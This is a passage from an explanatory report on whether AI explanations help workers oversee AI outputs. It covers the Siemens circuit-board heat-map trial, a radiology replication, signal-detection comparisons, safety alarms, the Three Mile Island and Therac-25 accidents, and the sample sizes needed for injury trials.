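|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards approved (of 28) | 2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Good boards rejected (of 172) | 3 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| All mistakes | 5 | 13.3 | 2.7 |

The AI made only five mistakes, so the rise from 86.4% to 96.9% in the share that workers overruled amounts to about half a board per worker. In the other ten or so mistakes that the heat map prevented, the AI was right and the worker would otherwise have overruled it.

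This includes most of the missed defects. Workers with only the score approved an average of five defective boards each, and the AI had correctly flagged at least four of those five. Perhaps they saw a low score, looked for the fault, did not find it and approved the board. A heat map would have shown them where to look. So the heat maps helped in this factory mainly by stopping workers from dismissing good advice, which is the opposite of overreliance.

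Workers with only the score did worse than the AI would have done alone, while workers who also had the heat map, which showed what the AI had found, did better than the AI. If Siemens had used the score without the map, adding a human check would have made inspection worse, at least on these boards.

The workers with heat maps were also no slower, at about five seconds per board in both groups.

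### The same kind of heat map in radiology

Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heat maps again improved performance, raising balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on X-rays with lesions and on X-rays without) from 79.1% to 83.8%. The radiologists found 90.4% of lesions with or without the maps, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

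Radiologists with the heat map overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong outputs, compared with 57.7% for those without it. The AI again made only five mistakes, so the difference is about a third of an X-ray per radiologist and may be chance. But it is in the opposite direction from the factory result, and signal detection helps show why both groups could still improve. The figures below for sensitivity (d′) and reluctance to override (c) are approximate because they are calculated from group averages.

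| | Wrong outputs overruled | Right outputs overruled | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, score only | 86.4% | 6.5% | 2.61 | 0.21 |
| Factory, with heat map | 96.9% | 1.4% | 4.06 | 0.17 |
| Radiologists, score only | 57.7% | 27.6% | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Radiologists, with heat map | 50.8% | 17.9% | 0.94 | 0.45 |

In the factory, the heat map made people much better at telling the AI's correct outputs from its wrong ones, but hardly changed their willingness to override it. The radiologists became only slightly better at telling them apart and more reluctant to override the AI. They did better overall mainly because they followed the AI more often and it was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays.

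The likely reason is that an inspector can confirm a defect by looking at the marked spot, while a radiologist may still be unsure after looking. An inspector can compare the marked corner of a board with the same corner of the reference image and see that a component is missing. A radiologist who looks at the marked area of a lung may see a faint shadow that could be a lesion or a blood vessel, and the map doesn't help to tell which it is.

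A smaller test with online workers who had no factory experience supports this. The heat map raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as the 7.7 points for Siemens employees. Senoner and colleagues expected explanations to work by letting experts compare the AI's reasoning with their own knowledge. The online workers improved without such knowledge, presumably because the reference image supplied what they needed.

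### Why the map helped and the paragraph did not

The two trials cannot show that employers should use pictures instead of text, because they differed in too many other ways. The Siemens AI was wrong on 5 boards in 200, whereas unaided screeners disagreed with GPT-4 in almost half their decisions. Each factory board also had a definite answer. The heat map was calculated from the image itself, while Lane and colleagues stress that GPT-4's reasons were plausible text, not a record of how it had reached its recommendation.

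The innovation trial offers a better comparison, because the same people saw the same kind of text about factual and judgement criteria. The text increased agreement with rejections only on judgement criteria. A screener can look for a prototype in the application, but the application can't prove whether a start-up deserves a reviewer's time. This fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help people only if they make an answer easier to check. It doesn't prove the theory, because people already agreed with 82% of the factual rejections when they saw no reasons, which left less room for an increase.

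Text can also direct people to something they can check. A message such as "component C14 missing, upper left" would probably help an inspector about as much as the heat map did, though nobody tested this at Siemens. In the warehouse, the nearest equivalent would be a timeline of the worker's shift that marks the ten minutes without scans and shows the packing records underneath. A fluent paragraph about her "sustained pattern of low engagement" would give the supervisor nothing to check, and reading it might take up the minute he would have spent on the records.

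### One site, one session

Each participant in the two trials took part on a single day, screeners for 60 to 90 minutes including training, and inspectors for at most 35 minutes. Neither trial can show whether inspectors would still look closely at every board after a year with an AI that is almost always right. Defects were also more common in the inspection trial than on a normal production line, which probably kept inspectors alert. Both groups of inspectors saw the same boards, so the higher defect rate does not bias the comparison between them, but the benefit could be larger or smaller when defects are rare.

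The participants were not randomly sampled from workplaces either. The factory experiment used employees from one shift at one Siemens site. Of the 56 who started, six did not finish on time, and the researchers excluded two who had approved every board. Those two are the inspectors an employer should worry about most, although the researchers report that including the excluded participants did not change their conclusions.

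The organisations that wanted the tools also helped to run the trials. Two of the researchers on the innovation trial work for MIT Solve. At Siemens, the researchers built and trained the AI they were testing, and in the published version by Senoner and colleagues, part of the team gives EthonAI, a Zurich company, as a present address. Such involvement is normal in field research, because outsiders cannot rearrange a production line. The Siemens team also registered its hypotheses in advance. But organisations whose reviewers routinely approve everything have little reason to invite researchers in, so published trials may come from workplaces that are better run than average.

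### Explained alarms and missed hazards

The factory trial is the closest thing to evidence on safety, but it concerned faulty products, not dangers to workers. No comparable trial seems to exist for hazard cameras, protective-equipment detection, predictive maintenance or control-room alarms. Such a trial would need to give some staff an alarm and others the same alarm with an explanation, then count how often each group responded correctly.

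Explanations should help users of some safety tools as they helped the inspectors. If a camera system detects a missing hard hat and marks the person in the picture, a site manager can see at once whether the person is bareheaded or wearing a hat of an unusual colour. If a predictive-maintenance system displays "bearing 3, rising vibration", a technician knows which bearing to listen to. A fatigue alarm is harder to check, like the radiologists' shadow, because a shift leader who looks at the operator may still not know whether she is dangerously tired.

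However, the factory result would not apply to hazards the system misses, because they trigger no alarm to explain. Inspectors looked at all 200 boards, including those the AI had scored as faultless, so they had a chance to find the defects it missed. But nobody watches all the footage from a safety camera, because employers buy the cameras to avoid doing so.

Health care has far more trials, and clinicians also work with alarms. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found that 76 of 87 studies comparing people with and without AI reported positive results. This is evidence that the AI helps, not that its explanations do. Explanations and displays of uncertainty featured in 53 studies and had both good and bad effects. The review also reports that frequent false alarms gave clinicians more to check and disrupted their work. An explanation could reduce that burden if it let staff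 dismiss a false alarm in seconds, but could increase it if they had to read a paragraph each time.

### Accidents with older machines

Published accident investigations in which an AI system's explanation was a central factor are hard to find. Two famous accidents with older technology show how a misleading or missing explanation can contribute to harm.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while a lamp on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The lamp showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, and operators did not realise that the valve was open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted. Like the warehouse's "+18", which accurately reflected the formula, the lamp was accurate about the signal, but the operators needed to know the valve's position.

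In 1986, a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 stopped during a treatment in Texas and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. The operator was used to harmless stoppages and pressed the key to continue, which gave the patient a second overdose. He died some months later. A clearer message might not have saved him, because the machine's reading wrongly showed that he had received too little radiation, and a faithful explanation based on that reading would have encouraged the operator to continue.

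Both accidents had several causes, including design faults and poor training, so neither shows that a better explanation alone would have prevented the harm. But they suggest that safety staff should ask where an explanation gets its information. A second, independent measurement, such as a sensor on the valve, can be more useful than a fuller explanation of the first.

### Whether explanations reduce injuries

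No study appears to link explanations of AI outputs to fewer accidents or injuries at work. For an explanation to reduce injuries, the system has to detect the hazard, someone has to believe the alarm and be able to act in time, and the action has to prevent an injury that would otherwise have happened. The factory trial measured the equivalent of the first two steps, detection and belief. A shift leader may trust a well-explained fatigue alarm but be unable to act on it because nobody is available to relieve the operator.

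The size of the trial needed helps to explain the gap. Suppose that 3 in 100 workers are injured each year, and that adding explanations to alarms would cut this by a fifth, to 2.4. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 11,400 workers in each group for a year, whereas the Siemens trial had 48 people. If the alarms concern only a tenth of all injuries, and explanations cut those by a fifth, each group would need about 117,000 workers. The real numbers would be higher, because a trial would have to assign whole sites to one kind of alarm or the other, and workers at the same site share many risks.

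Researchers could measure the earlier steps with far fewer people. They could stage hazards, such as a dummy in a restricted area, and record how many staff respond and how quickly, with and without an explanation. They could also count how many hazards a site removes after an alarm. Near-miss reports are a poorer measure, because people who are given explanations with alarms may learn to recognise and report events they used to ignore. Reports would then rise even as the site became safer, and an employer who judged the system by the number of reports might switch it off.
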